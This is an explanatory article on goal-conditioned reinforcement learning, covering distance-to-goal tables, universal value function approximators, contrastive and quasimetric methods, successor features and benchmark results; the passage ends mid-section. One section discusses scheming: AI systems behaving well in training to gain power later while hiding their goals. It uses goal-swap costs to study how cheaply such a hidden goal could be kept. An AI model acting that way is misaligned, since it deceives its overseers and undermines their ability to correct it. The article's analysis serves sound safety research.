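# Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning: many goals in one network, and what it costs to change the goal

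## Goals, policies and what it costs to change a goal

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one system, usually a neural network, to reach many goals. The network takes the current situation and a description of the goal as inputs, and returns an action. Changing the goal input changes how the network acts without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Most examples, such as an arm that can push a box to any point on a table, come from robotics.

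If many goals can share one network, much of what the network has learned is presumably useful for any goal, and the part specific to any single goal may be small. How small it is, and in what sense, also matters outside robotics, to people who worry that a capable AI system could end up pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.

### Reinforcement learning on sixteen squares

A robot moves on a four-by-four grid. Its *state* is the square it occupies, and at each step it picks one of four *actions*: north, south, east or west. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. The *dynamics* of the environment are the rules that determine the next state from the current state and action. The designer adds a *reward*, a number the robot receives after every move. Here the reward is 1 for arriving at the top right square, which ends the attempt (an *episode*), and 0 for any other move.

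A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. On a grid this small, it can be a list with one action for each square. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Most methods give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a *discount factor*, written γ and slightly below 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the first move has a weight of 1, one on the second has 0.9, and one on the third has 0.81.

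The *value function* gives the total discounted reward that the robot can expect from each state under a given policy. Under the best policy, the square just left of the goal has a value of 1, and the bottom left corner, six moves away, has a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Many algorithms store the *action value* Q(s, a), which is the expected total after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. With 16 squares and 4 actions, this takes a table of 64 numbers. The robot can also get its policy from the table by choosing the action with the highest value on its square. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, fills in the table from experience. After each move, it moves the entry for that square and action towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action on the new square. The algorithm needs no description of the dynamics in advance.

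If the goal moves to the bottom left corner, the walls and moves work as before, but 48 of the 64 numbers are now wrong. The other 16 are still right because they belong to moves that end on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where every square is three moves from both the old goal and the new one. The square that had a value of 1 is five moves from the new goal, so its value should be 0.66, and the best action there is now west or south instead of east. A robot with only this table has to learn again, even if it has already tried every move on every square.

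### A goal is less than a task

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues, distinguishes tasks from goals. A *task* is a complete problem, with its states, actions, dynamics, starting positions and reward, and two tasks may differ in any of these. Two *goals* differ only in the reward function. Moving the target to the bottom left corner gives the robot a new goal. Building a wall across the middle of the grid, or icing the floor so that the robot slides, gives it a new task even if the target stays where it is.

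In the survey's definition, a goal consists of a compact description, such as a pair of coordinates, and a function that measures progress towards it. A pair of coordinates is not a goal until someone has specified what should end up there.

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the effect of a change in dynamics with a wheeled robot that learned, on carpet, to predict how many time steps it would need to stop from a spin. The robot was then suspended in the air and later set down on a wood floor, and after each change it had to relearn the stopping time. The outdated prediction would have made it worse at any goal that required stopping at a particular angle. A new goal leaves all such knowledge true, so one would expect it to require less learning than a new task. But the learner must also have stored the knowledge in a form it can use for the new goal, and the 64-number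 table did not hold it in such a form.

### From one policy per goal to a goal as input

*Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) proposed DG learning (for "distance to goal"), which improves on training a separate table for each of the sixteen goals. It uses one table with a third index for the goal. The entry DG(s, a, g) estimates how many steps the robot needs to get from square s to square g if it starts with action a. The policy maps the current square and the goal square to an action. There is no separate reward function, because g fully specifies the task. On a grid without randomness, a distance of d steps corresponds to a value of γ^(d−1), so the step count can replace the value function without losing information.

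A companion paper, Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, sets out the update rule. When the robot takes action a on square s and lands on square s′, the algorithm sets

DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) · DG(s, a, g) + α · (1 + the smallest DG(s′, a′, g) over all actions a′)

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and the distance from g to itself is 0. Suppose α is 0.4, the old estimate is 2 steps, and the best estimate from the new square is 3. The new estimate is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (1 + 3) = 2.8.

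The calculation does not depend on which goal the robot was pursuing. A move from s to s′ is evidence about the distance to every square on the grid, so the algorithm can use that one move to correct the entries for all sixteen goals. Kaelbling calls this all-goals updating. The extra corrections do not help the robot reach its current goal, but they help when the goal changes. In her experiments, the algorithm learned to reach changing goals with about a tenth of the data that Q-learning needed. This suggests that the saving is large, but the factor of ten is not a precise estimate, because the test world was simulated and only moderately large, and Q-learning was a weak baseline that cannot carry anything over from one goal to the next.

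The saving in experience requires more storage. The table for the small grid has 16 × 16 × 4 = 1,024 entries, compared with 64 for a single goal, and a grid of 10,000 squares would need 400 million. The computation needed to learn from each move also grows in proportion to the number of squares. Kaelbling reduced these demands by using landmarks. The robot stores distances only to squares in its own neighbourhood and to neighbouring landmarks, and it reaches a distant goal by heading for one landmark after another. This saves space because many goals share the same stored distances. In runs of 20,000 steps, with a new random goal each time the robot reached the old one, the landmark version ran more than three times as fast and performed better early on. Its final performance was somewhat lower, partly because travelling via landmarks made its paths less direct.

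Sutton and colleagues took a different approach to many goals with *Horde*, a system of many small learners called demons. Each demon learns a value function that answers its own question about the future. Its reward function, policy and condition for treating an episode as over can all differ from those of other demons. The demons share the same description of the robot's sensors as input, but each has its own weights. They all learn at once from whatever the robot is doing. Learning about one policy from behaviour produced by another is called *off-policy* learning, and reliable algorithms for doing it with approximate value functions were only a few years old at the time.

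In Sutton and colleagues' main test of learning several goals at once, the robot spun in place for 100,000 steps of about a tenth of a second each, turning left, turning right or stopping at random. Eight demons learned from this shared experience, each with the goal of maximizing a different sensor reading, such as the signal from one of the infrared proximity sensors or the speed of a wheel. When the researchers gave each demon control of the robot in turn, all eight performed close to the best possible. A single demon that controlled the robot from the start needed about 25,000 steps to do similarly well, so training eight that way, one after another, would have taken about 200,000 steps, twice as many. Sutton and colleagues project that the same 100,000 steps could have served thousands or even millions of demons, but they did not measure this for goals of this kind. *Scaling Life-long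 Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) describes earlier work in which a robot learned thousands of value functions accurately in real time, but all for a single policy.

This saving depends on the data covering each goal. Random spinning brings the robot past every angle at which one of those sensors peaks, so the data contained what each demon needed. The same data would not have helped with a goal across the room. Horde also saved nothing on storage. In the spinning test, each demon had a separate weight for each of the more than 6,000 components in the sensor description.

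Both systems reuse experience across goals, but neither can handle a goal that has had no updates of its own, because that goal's table entries or demon are still untrained. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the separate entries with one network that takes both state and goal as input in *Universal Value Function Approximators*.

### The question that scheming raises

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the worry that advanced AI systems might scheme, meaning that they behave well in training as a means of gaining power later, for themselves or for other AI systems. Scheming is narrower than faking good behaviour in general, and differs from seeking reward for its own sake. Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that standard methods would produce a schemer if applied to a goal-directed system that understands its own situation and is somewhat better than humans.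 His basic reason for concern is that if good behaviour in training is a good route to power, a very wide variety of goals would motivate it, so good behaviour would be weak evidence of which goal the system has.

A capable system could serve a hidden goal of this sort with little loss of competence, meaning its ability to reach goals and its knowledge of how the world responds to actions, if it worked like the DG table. There, the goal is one index, and what the robot has learned about moves applies equally to every square. In a system whose goals and abilities became entangled as they developed, changing the goal might remove some of the ability. Research on goal-conditioned policies does not study schemers, but it does measure what it takes for a system that can already reach some goals to reach more.

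### Five costs of one more goal

Calling an additional goal "cheap" can mean several things, and the description can be true in one sense and false in another. The last column of the table uses the DG table for the sixteen-square grid as its example.

| Cost | What it counts | One more goal in the DG table |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Numbers or bits needed to name the goal | 4 bits (one square out of 16) |
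| Parameters | Weights or stored numbers used only for that goal | 64 numbers |
| Training | Extra experience needed before the agent can reach it | No extra moves, but one more update per move |
| Decision | Extra computation for each action | None |
| Interference | Performance lost on other goals | None |

The DG table stores separate entries for each goal, so the sixteenth goal needs as many parameters as the first, which is the most a design could reasonably use. The separate entries also prevent interference, since correcting one goal's entries leaves the others unchanged. A neural network that takes the goal as an input can add a goal with almost no new parameters, because all goals share the same weights. Sharing weights causes interference, though, because a training update that improves the network on one goal changes weights that other goals rely on. Counting only the added parameters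 would therefore leave out the effect on other goals.

Grid examples make it easiest to overlook the computation needed to choose an action. Choosing an action from the DG table means comparing four numbers, whatever the goal and however many goals the table covers. An ordinary network with a goal input also runs the same calculation for every goal. A system that reasons from a goal to an action may need more computation for some goals than for others, and Carlsmith counts a schemer's extra reasoning separately from the space its goal takes up in the weights.

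Specification cost can be a very poor stand-in for the other costs, though it is the most tempting one to use because it is the easiest to calculate. A robot arm illustrates the problem.

### Three numbers for a robot arm

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of simulated tasks that became a common test for goal-conditioned methods. *LaGEA* (2025) still uses the four that involve the Fetch arm, a robot arm with seven degrees of freedom and a two-fingered gripper. In all four, the goal is the three coordinates of a target position. The reward is 0 when the gripper or object, depending on the task, is within 5 centimetres of the target and −1 otherwise, so every miss earns the same reward however close it is. Specifying a target to that precision within a cube one metre on a side takes only 13 bits.

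In the first task, the arm moves its gripper to a target. Plappert and colleagues found this so easy that even partly broken programs sometimes learned it, and they warn against drawing conclusions from it. The second task is to push a box to a target on the table with the fingers locked. The third is to hit a puck so that it slides beyond the arm's reach and friction stops it at the target. The fourth is to grasp a box and carry it to a point that may be in the air. Each target is still specified by three numbers. The researchers trained DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous movements, in four configurations, with and without hindsight relabeling (which reuses a past attempt as training data for a goal it happened to reach). All four configurations solved reaching, but the versions without relabeling fell clearly behind on the other three tasks. Each training run for reaching, pushing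 or carrying lasted 4.75 million steps, or about 53 hours of continuous movement at the arm's 25 actions per second. Sliding got four times as many rounds of training.

In their tasks for a simulated robotic hand, placing the five fingertips at chosen points takes fifteen numbers to specify, and the hand learned it with relative ease. Turning a pen to a chosen position and angle takes only seven, but no configuration fully solved it, because the pen keeps slipping and catching between the fingers. The length of a goal's description depends on how many ways the target can vary. The pen task was much harder to learn despite its shorter description because difficulty depends on what the hand has to do to reach the target.

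These comparisons arguably mix up goals and tasks, because the pushing environment contains a box and the reaching environment does not, so the dynamics differ as well as the reward. *CURIOUS* (2018) offers a cleaner comparison, with one simulated Fetch arm, two cubes on a table, and several kinds of goal in the same environment. The arm may have to bring its gripper to a point in space, bring a cube to a point, or stack one cube on the other. The same three coordinates can be a target for the gripper or for a cube, so a full specification has to include the kind of goal. This adds only a few bits, but they determine whether the movement is easy or hard. The environment can also include cubes that move at random beyond the arm's reach. A target for one of these cubes takes two coordinates to specify, but no amount of training will enable the arm to put the cube there.

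In these examples, most of the training goes into learning a kind of goal, and much less into each single target. A robot arm needs hours of practice to learn to push a box to its first target. Once it has learned to push the box to points all over the table, a new point only requires three new numbers. A claim that a system could take on a new goal with little extra training therefore depends largely on whether the system has already learned the kind of behavior the goal requires.

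### Three kinds of goal swap

A goal swap makes a trained system serve a different goal, and there are three ways to carry one out.

Someone can change the goal input, by looking up a different g in the DG table or typing in another target for the Fetch arm. This takes no further training and leaves the weights unchanged. It works only for systems that have a goal input, and only as well as earlier training has prepared them for the new value. Changing the input takes little effort, but that doesn't count those 4.75 million steps of earlier training.

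A programmer can change a goal by editing the weights directly. The robot with a Q-table for the top right corner has no goal input, but a programmer could overwrite the table's 64 numbers with the correct ones for the bottom left corner, and the robot would head there at once, without any practice. The programmer has to know which numbers to change and what to change them to. On a grid, working that out takes an afternoon at most. In a large network, nobody has labelled the weights, so finding the ones that encode a goal is a research problem, and there may be no small set of them to find.

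Someone can also retrain the system with a new reward. This requires no knowledge of what is inside the system, so it is the most widely applicable of the three methods. But the system needs more experience, and the retraining can interfere with anything it could do before. In the extreme case, the Q-table, learning the new goal erases the old one.

The three swaps can differ greatly in difficulty within the same system, so the ease of one is weak evidence about the others. This matters for scheming because experiments on goal-conditioned policies mostly measure the first swap, in which a researcher supplies the goal from outside. A schemer's own weights or memory would have to maintain its goal, since no operator would supply it. The ease of changing an input would carry over to this stored goal only if the rest of the network used it much as it uses a supplied one.

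## Universal value functions: one network for every state and goal

With the goal as an input, the value function becomes V(s, g), the discounted reward the agent can expect from state s if it pursues goal g as well as possible. To choose actions, the agent needs the matching action value, Q(s, a, g). Schaul and colleagues call a network that estimates either function for a whole family of goals a *universal value function approximator*, or UVFA.

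An ordinary value network already generalizes over states. Neighbouring squares on a grid tend to have similar values, so learning about one square improves the network's estimate for the next. Schaul and colleagues pointed out that goals are related in the same way, since pushing a box to one point on a table takes nearly the same movements as pushing it to a point two centimetres away. A network with a goal input can use this similarity to generalize over goals too. But it returns a value for any goal, including goals for which that value is badly wrong.

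### Two ways to combine a state and a goal

The simplest UVFA concatenates the state and goal vectors into one input. The network mixes them from the first layer onwards, so no later part of it processes the goal alone.

The other design has two streams. One network, φ, turns the state into a list of n numbers, and another, ψ, turns the goal into a list of the same length, the *goal embedding*. A simple function, usually the dot product, then combines the two lists into the value. The dot product multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose n is 3, the state's numbers are (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) and the goal's are (1, 0.5, 2). The value is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.8. The state's numbers don't depend on the goal, so for another goal with the embedding (0, 1, 3), the same state has a value of 0 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If the design is used to estimate Q instead of V, φ also takes the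 action as input.

With a dot product, the goal can only change the weights on n features of the state. If those features omit something that matters for a goal, no goal embedding can recover it. When goals are themselves states, the two streams can share their first layers, so what the network learns about a square as a starting point also helps it represent that square as a destination.

### Factoring the table of values

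If the correct values are known for some states and goals, either design can learn them by regression, adjusting all the weights to reduce the error. The two-stream design can also be trained in two stages.

In the first stage, the algorithm arranges the known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. It then finds a short list of numbers for each row and each column, so that the dot product of a row's list and a column's list is close to the value in the cell where they meet. This stage uses only the values, not any description of the states or goals. In the second stage, φ learns to produce each row's list from a description of the state, and ψ learns to produce each column's list from a description of the goal. On a grid with two rooms, Schaul and colleagues found this two-stage method about ten times as fast as training the whole network at once.

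The length of the lists is the *rank* of the factorization. With 100 states and 100 goals, the full table has 10,000 values. A rank-3 factorization stores three numbers for each state and three for each goal, or 600 in total. One more goal adds 100 values to the full table but only 3 numbers to the factorization. If three numbers per state are enough, the new goal's values from three well-chosen states give three linear equations that determine its embedding, and the embedding gives the other 97 values. A trained ψ can also compute the embedding from the goal's description, so the new goal adds no stored numbers.

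The saving depends on the 300 numbers that describe the states. The algorithm fitted them to the first 100 goals, so they may lack information needed for the next goal.

### What the 2015 network could reach

Schaul and colleagues ran most of their tests on two kinds of small grid, a four-room maze and Lava World, which has squares that kill the agent and doors that teleport it to the next room. They measured *policy quality*, the reward an agent collects when it acts on the estimated values, scaled so that random movement scores 0% and the best possible behaviour scores 100%.

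The researchers tested the effect of rank using correct values that they supplied. Policy quality reached the optimum at a low rank, while the error in the values kept shrinking as the rank rose. An agent only needs to know which action has the highest value, so an error that leaves the order of the actions unchanged does no harm. In a rank-3 factorization of the four-room maze, one of the three numbers seemed to separate corners from the interior of rooms, and the other two together seemed to encode the room. At rank 7, policy quality declined gradually as the researchers removed more of the table's entries.

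A table with missing entries still has some values for every goal. To test goals with no values at all, the researchers trained a rank-7 network on a random half of the possible goals in a one-room Lava World of 7 by 7 squares. The network reached a useful level of policy quality on the other half. Most of those goals had training goals nearby, because the split was random.

In a harder test, all the training goals lay in three rooms of the four-room maze and all the test goals in the fourth. Policy quality on the test goals was 24%, plus or minus 8%. Random movement scores 0, so the network had learned something about the fourth room, but an agent using it would have done far worse than one trained on goals there. The result also depended on training that included the fourth room's squares as states.

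In a three-room Lava World, a network that had already learned one set of goals performed well on a new set after about 1,000 more training samples. The same network needed 100,000 when trained from scratch. This is the paper's most direct evidence that a trained network can learn new goals from little extra data. But each sample gave the network a correct value, which an agent exploring by itself would not have, so the saving in experience could be quite different.

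The remaining tests used values learned from experience instead of supplied ones. In one test, 12 Horde demons learned values for 12 goals in a three-room Lava World. Their estimates filled the table used to train a UVFA with six-number embeddings. The UVFA's mean squared error was 0.6 on those 12 goals and 0.4 on 25 goals that no demon had learned. The researchers considered these errors adequate but did not report policy quality for this test.

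They then used the arcade game Ms Pacman, where each goal was to eat one pellet, specified by its screen coordinates. They trained 150 demons from the screen image and used 29 of them to train a UVFA. For five other pellets, the UVFA's predicted values looked similar, side by side, to those the pellets' own demons had learned. They reported only preliminary impressions of how well an agent would play with these values.

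A UVFA can also learn without demons, by *bootstrapping*, which means correcting one estimate with the help of another. The algorithm picks a recorded move from s to s′ and a goal g at random, and sets

Q(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a, g) + α · (r + γ · the largest Q(s′, a′, g) over all actions a′)

where r is 1 if the move reached g and 0 otherwise, and γ is set to 0 once the agent reaches g. Kaelbling's rule has the same form, with steps in place of rewards. In a network, though, each correction also shifts the shared weights that produce the estimate on the right-hand side, and learning can become unstable. Schaul and colleagues made it more stable by replacing the dot product with γ raised to the power of the distance between the two embeddings, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 1. On a two-room grid of 10 by 10 squares, the network generalized well if it had trained on about a quarter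 of the possible state-goal pairs. It did not reach optimal policy quality, even so.

### Learning values by telling futures apart

Later methods kept the goal embedding but learned it in other ways. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used neither bootstrapping nor a designer's reward function. They defined the value of a goal, Q(s, a, g), as the probability that the agent is at g a random number of steps after taking action a in state s, where each step has probability 1 − γ of being the last. With γ = 0.9, the average is ten steps.

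A network can learn this probability by classifying pairs. Each pair combines a state and action with a second state, which in half of the pairs came later in the same attempt, after a random wait of this kind, and in the rest comes from anywhere in the data. The network embeds both parts of the pair and uses the dot product of the two embeddings to tell which kind of pair it is. Like hindsight relabeling, this method treats whatever the agent reached as a goal.

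The best possible classifier outputs log(p/q), where p is the probability of reaching g after this action and q is the fraction of all recorded states that are g. If q is 1% and g makes up 4% of the sampled futures after a move north, the output is log 4, or about 1.39. If g makes up 0.5% of them after a move south, the output is log 0.5, or about −0.69. North is therefore the better move, and dividing by q doesn't affect the comparison because q is the same for both moves. A separate policy network learns to choose actions with high outputs, given the state and goal.

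The drawback is that the recorded futures come from attempts at many different goals. The classifier learns how often the agent ended up at g after an action, which can be much less often than if the agent had been trying to reach g. Training alternates between fitting the classifier, improving the policy and collecting new data. To prove that this converges, Eysenbach and colleagues had to add a step that discards some examples. In their experiments, the contrastive methods succeeded more often than earlier methods on a range of goal-reaching tasks, including tasks with camera images as input. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) still builds on the same definition of value.

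### Values as distances

Another group of methods uses a fact about the correct values that a dot product ignores. If every step costs 1, nothing is discounted and actions have predictable results, then −V(s, g) under the best policy is the length of the shortest path from s to g. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) traces this observation to quasimetric RL, a method from 2023. A *quasimetric* is a distance that may differ between the two directions of a trip. A robot can drop off a ledge in one step and need twenty to climb back. The distance from a state to itself is 0, and a detour is never shorter than the best route:

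d(s₁, s₃) ≤ d(s₁, s₂) + d(s₂, s₃)

An ordinary network can break this rule. It might estimate 3 steps from A to B, 4 from B to C and 12 from A to C, even though going through B takes only 7. If the network's output is a quasimetric by construction, then once it has learned the two short trips from experience, its estimate from A to C can be at most 7, even if the agent has never made that trip.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, proved that optimal discounted values also obey a triangle inequality, and they designed a network whose estimates obey it too. The network estimates −Q as the sum of an ordinary distance between two embeddings and a second term that can differ by direction. To test whether both terms were needed, they used a square with one zone where the agent could not move downwards. They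 trained networks on 20 pairs of points with known path lengths, then tested their predictions on 10,000 other pairs. A network with only the ordinary distance could not represent the one-way zone accurately. On 12 standard goal-reaching tasks, the full design needed less experience than the other architectures, including a dot-product network of about the same size.

### Deeper networks

Most of these methods used networks with two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used contrastive RL to train much deeper ones on simulated arms, four-legged "ants" and humanoids. The agents had no demonstrations and had to explore from scratch. An agent's score was the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that it spent near its goal. Networks of up to 64 layers scored 2 to 5 times as high as 4-layer networks on arm tasks, over 20 times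 as high in some long mazes and over 50 times as high on some humanoid tasks. Since no agent can score above 1,000, a fiftyfold gain means that the 4-layer agent spent at most 20 steps near the goal, so the largest gains were on tasks that small networks could hardly do.

The researchers tried 1,024 layers only on humanoid mazes, where performance was still improving. Only the two embedding networks were that deep, because training became unstable when the policy network had more than 512 layers. Performance often improved in jumps. A 4-layer humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target, while a 16-layer one walked. At 256 layers, the humanoid learned to vault over a wall in its way.

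In one experiment, an ant in a U-shaped maze trained only on goals at most 3 units from its starting point and was then tested on goals up to 6 units away. With a 4-layer network it reached only the nearest test goal, at 4 units, while with a 64-layer network it sometimes reached the farthest. In a related maze, a 4-layer network gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line but behind a wall, while a 64-layer network's values followed the corridor. So the deeper network had learned more about the maze, which helps with every goal in it.

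Depth also changed what data the agents collected. Wang and colleagues had a deep and a shallow network learn from the experience of a third network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the third network was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow and explored poorly. Depth also helped little when agents learned from a fixed set of recordings, where 4 layers often worked best.

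### Which goals remain hard to reach

*OGBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark for goal-conditioned methods, tests *offline* learning, in which an agent learns from fixed recordings of behaviour. The recordings contain no rewards, and the agent then has to reach goals it receives at test time. The benchmark has 85 data sets, covering mazes, robot arms that move cubes, and other environments.

In *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on 23 of these data sets, with five test goals for each. Averaging their results gives a success rate of about 20% for contrastive RL, 19% for quasimetric RL and 60% for their own method, GITA. Success rates differ greatly between tasks. In the table, "short recordings" means that no recording covers a whole long route, so the agent has to join pieces of several.

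| Task (success in %) | Contrastive RL | Quasimetric RL | GITA | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 83 | 75 | 91 | 91 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 3 | 1 | 89 | 91 |
| Point, giant maze, short recordings | 0 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Ant, giant maze, short recordings | 0 | 0 | 38 | 38 |
| Ant, giant maze, short recordings, camera images | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Arm with two cubes | 10 | 1 | 3 | 40 |
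| Arm with two cubes, camera images | 6 | 6 | 75 | 75 |

Distance is a large part of the problem in the mazes. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, a state 10 steps from the goal has a value about 0.91 lower than a state 9 steps away. At 500 steps, one step of progress changes the value by less than 0.007, on a scale that runs to about −99. The network's error easily exceeds that, so the values don't show which way leads to the goal. GITA treats several steps as one when it learns values. It draws the number of steps at random for each training example and gives it to the value network as an input. The policy then learns from the values for several step counts at once, with the most weight on those that show the clearest progress towards a goal. GITA also picks a nearby subgoal first and then an action to reach it.

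*Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Choi, Lee and Seo, 2026) goes further by having one network produce a series of subgoals, from the farthest to the nearest, before each action. This adds computation to every decision, but if the number of subgoals is fixed, the amount is the same for any final goal. Performance can also improve without subgoals. In *MSPR* (Chidambaram Adaikkappan, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2026), a method that doesn't use them averaged 67% on 12 OGBench tasks, compared with 54% for HIQL, an established method that does. This selection of tasks differs from that of Dutenhefner and colleagues, so the two sets of averages are not comparable.

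The cube tasks are hard for other reasons. In the two-cube task without camera images, a fairly simple form of Q-learning with a goal input reached 40%, far ahead of every method with subgoals. Surprisingly, GITA did much better when it worked from images. Dutenhefner and colleagues, following *OGBench*, attribute this to the recordings. Those for the version without images leave it unclear which action or subgoal fits a given situation, while those for the image version cover more situations and are more consistent.

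Serving many goals with one network cannot be the whole difficulty either, because tasks with a single fixed goal can also be hard. *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) reports results on single-goal versions of the OGBench tasks with an ordinary reward. Its method succeeded in 10% of attempts with three cubes and 48% on the first task of the largest button puzzle.

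## How large the goal-specific part of a value function is

In the two-stream design, a goal affects the value function only through its embedding. Schaul and colleagues found that three to seven numbers per goal were enough on small grids. They fitted these numbers to a table of correct values. For many goals no fitting is needed, because simple algebra separates the part of the value that depends on the goal from the part that doesn't.

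### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a reward that is a weighted sum of features. A *feature* is a number that describes a move, such as 1 if the robot picks up a cup and 0 if it doesn't. If φ is the list of features and w is a list of weights, one for each feature, then

r = φ · w

The dynamics and the robot's actions determine which features occur, and w determines how much each one is worth. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a factory whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods change.

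The action value is the expected discounted sum of rewards. Since every reward in the sum contains the same w, it can move outside the brackets:

Q(s, a) = E[φ₁ · w + γ φ₂ · w + γ² φ₃ · w + …] = E[φ₁ + γ φ₂ + γ² φ₃ + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

The entries of ψ are the *successor features*. Each is the expected discounted total of one feature if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent can learn ψ with any standard algorithm for learning values, because it can treat each feature as a reward. Successor features extend Peter Dayan's 1993 *successor representation*, which predicts the expected discounted number of visits to each state.

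Suppose a room contains cups and balls. The first feature counts cups the robot picks up and the second counts balls. From its present square the robot can go left or right, after which it follows a policy it learned earlier:

ψ(left) = (0.81, 0.50) and ψ(right) = (0.30, 0.90)

With γ = 0.9, the 0.81 could come from one cup that the robot is certain to pick up on its third move. Three goals give these values:

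| Goal | w | Value of left | Value of right | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect cups | (1, 0) | 0.81 | 0.30 | Left |
| Collect balls | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.90 | Right |
| Collect balls, avoid cups | (−1, 1) | −0.31 | 0.60 | Right |

A new goal changes only the two numbers in w. If the robot isn't told w, it can work it out from the rewards it observes, usually by a linear regression of rewards on features, as *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) describes. In this room, one rewarded cup and one rewarded ball would be enough.

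### When a new goal needs a new policy

The values in the table are correct for a robot that makes one move and then returns to its old policy. For the third goal, going right is worth only 0.60 because the old policy will later pick up cups, which now lowers the value by 0.30. A robot that had learned to walk around the cups might get the full 0.90. Choosing the better action on every square produces a policy at least as good as the old one, but it may be far from the best. ψ depends on the policy, and the best policy depends on the goal, so changing w alone leaves ψ describing behaviour that suits an earlier goal.

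Barreto and colleagues respond by storing ψ for several old policies. In each state, the agent uses the new w to compute the value of every action under every stored policy, then takes the action with the highest value. They call this *generalized policy improvement*. Suppose the robot also has a policy from an earlier goal that penalized cups, with ψ(left) = (0, 0.73) and ψ(right) = (0.20, 0.81). Under w = (−1, 1), this policy's values are 0.73 for left and 0.61 for right. The highest of the four values is now 0.73, so the robot goes left instead of right.

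If the stored values are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well from every state as each of the old ones. It can beat them all when different policies are best in different places. A second theorem limits how far it can fall short of the best possible policy:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max · distance from w to the nearest stored w + ε)

Here φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector and ε is the largest error in the stored values. With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1, ε = 0 and a w of length 1, total rewards lie between −10 and 10. The loss is at most 2 if a stored goal is at a distance of 0.1. At a distance of 1 the limit is 20, which is no help because total rewards can't differ by more than that anyway. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends guarantees of this kind to rewards that the features cannot express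 exactly.

In a test with four rooms, an agent had to collect good objects, avoid bad ones and reach a goal region. The values of the three kinds of object changed every 20,000 moves, for 250 tasks in all. With successor features, the agent collected more than twice as much reward per task as with another method that reused old policies. With that method, it collected about twice as much as with Q-learning. But the program stored a complete new ψ for every task, so ψ, rather than w, made up most of what each new goal added. Barreto and colleagues suggest storing a new ψ only when w is far from all the earlier ones. The stored policies also add computation to each decision. With 20 of them and four actions, the agent compares 80 values at every step, whatever the goal.

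They also trained a simulated two-jointed arm on 4 of 12 target positions. Training on any one of the 4 improved the arm's performance on all the other targets, including the 8 it never trained on. However, the features φ were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had built those 8 goals into φ.

### A separate input for the policy

Instead of storing a growing collection of policies, a single network can take a description of the policy as an input. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, describe each policy by the weights z of the goal for which it is best. The value of that policy for a goal w is then

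Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z) · w

For instance, with z = (0, 1) and w = (−1, 1), this is the value of the ball-collecting policy for a robot that should now avoid cups. Setting z equal to w gives a universal value function, as *Robust Successor Features* (2026) restates. The agent can also apply generalized policy improvement to several values of z.

A z from training gives an accurate ψ, but for a policy that suits a different goal. Setting z to the new w selects the right policy, but ψ may be inaccurate because the network has never trained on that policy.

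Borsa and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a traveller in a new town. One place has the best coffee, another has the best food, and five more serve both but take some effort to find. An agent trained only on coffee alone and food alone has two policies. Neither leads it to look for the other five places, so combining them works poorly for most mixed preferences. A universal successor features approximator trained on the same two goals quickly came close to the best possible result, because it had also learned ψ for policies suited to random mixtures. It learned this from the same experience, without ever receiving a mixed goal.

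The researchers then tested an agent with a first-person view of a 3D room containing televisions, balls, hats and balloons. It trained on four goals, each rewarding one kind of object. Without further learning, it did well on mixed goals, including some that penalized objects, which it had never experienced. Ordinary UVFAs did quite well, but clearly worse. At first, the four training policies gave better results than z = w, but z = w almost caught up after the researchers trained the network on a wider range of z. The goal took four numbers both before and after this change, so the improvement came from what the shared network had learned.

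### Computing a goal vector from rewards

All these methods depend on choosing or learning features that suit the goals. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, avoid this by predicting future states directly. For a given policy, the *successor measure* M is the discounted time the agent can expect to spend on each state-action pair from each starting pair. Multiplying these times by the rewards and adding them up gives Q for any reward function. The sixteen-square grid has 64 state-action pairs, so each policy's M is a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers.

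*Forward-backward representations*, or FB, compress these tables with two networks:

M(s, a, s′, a′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) · ρ(s′, a′)

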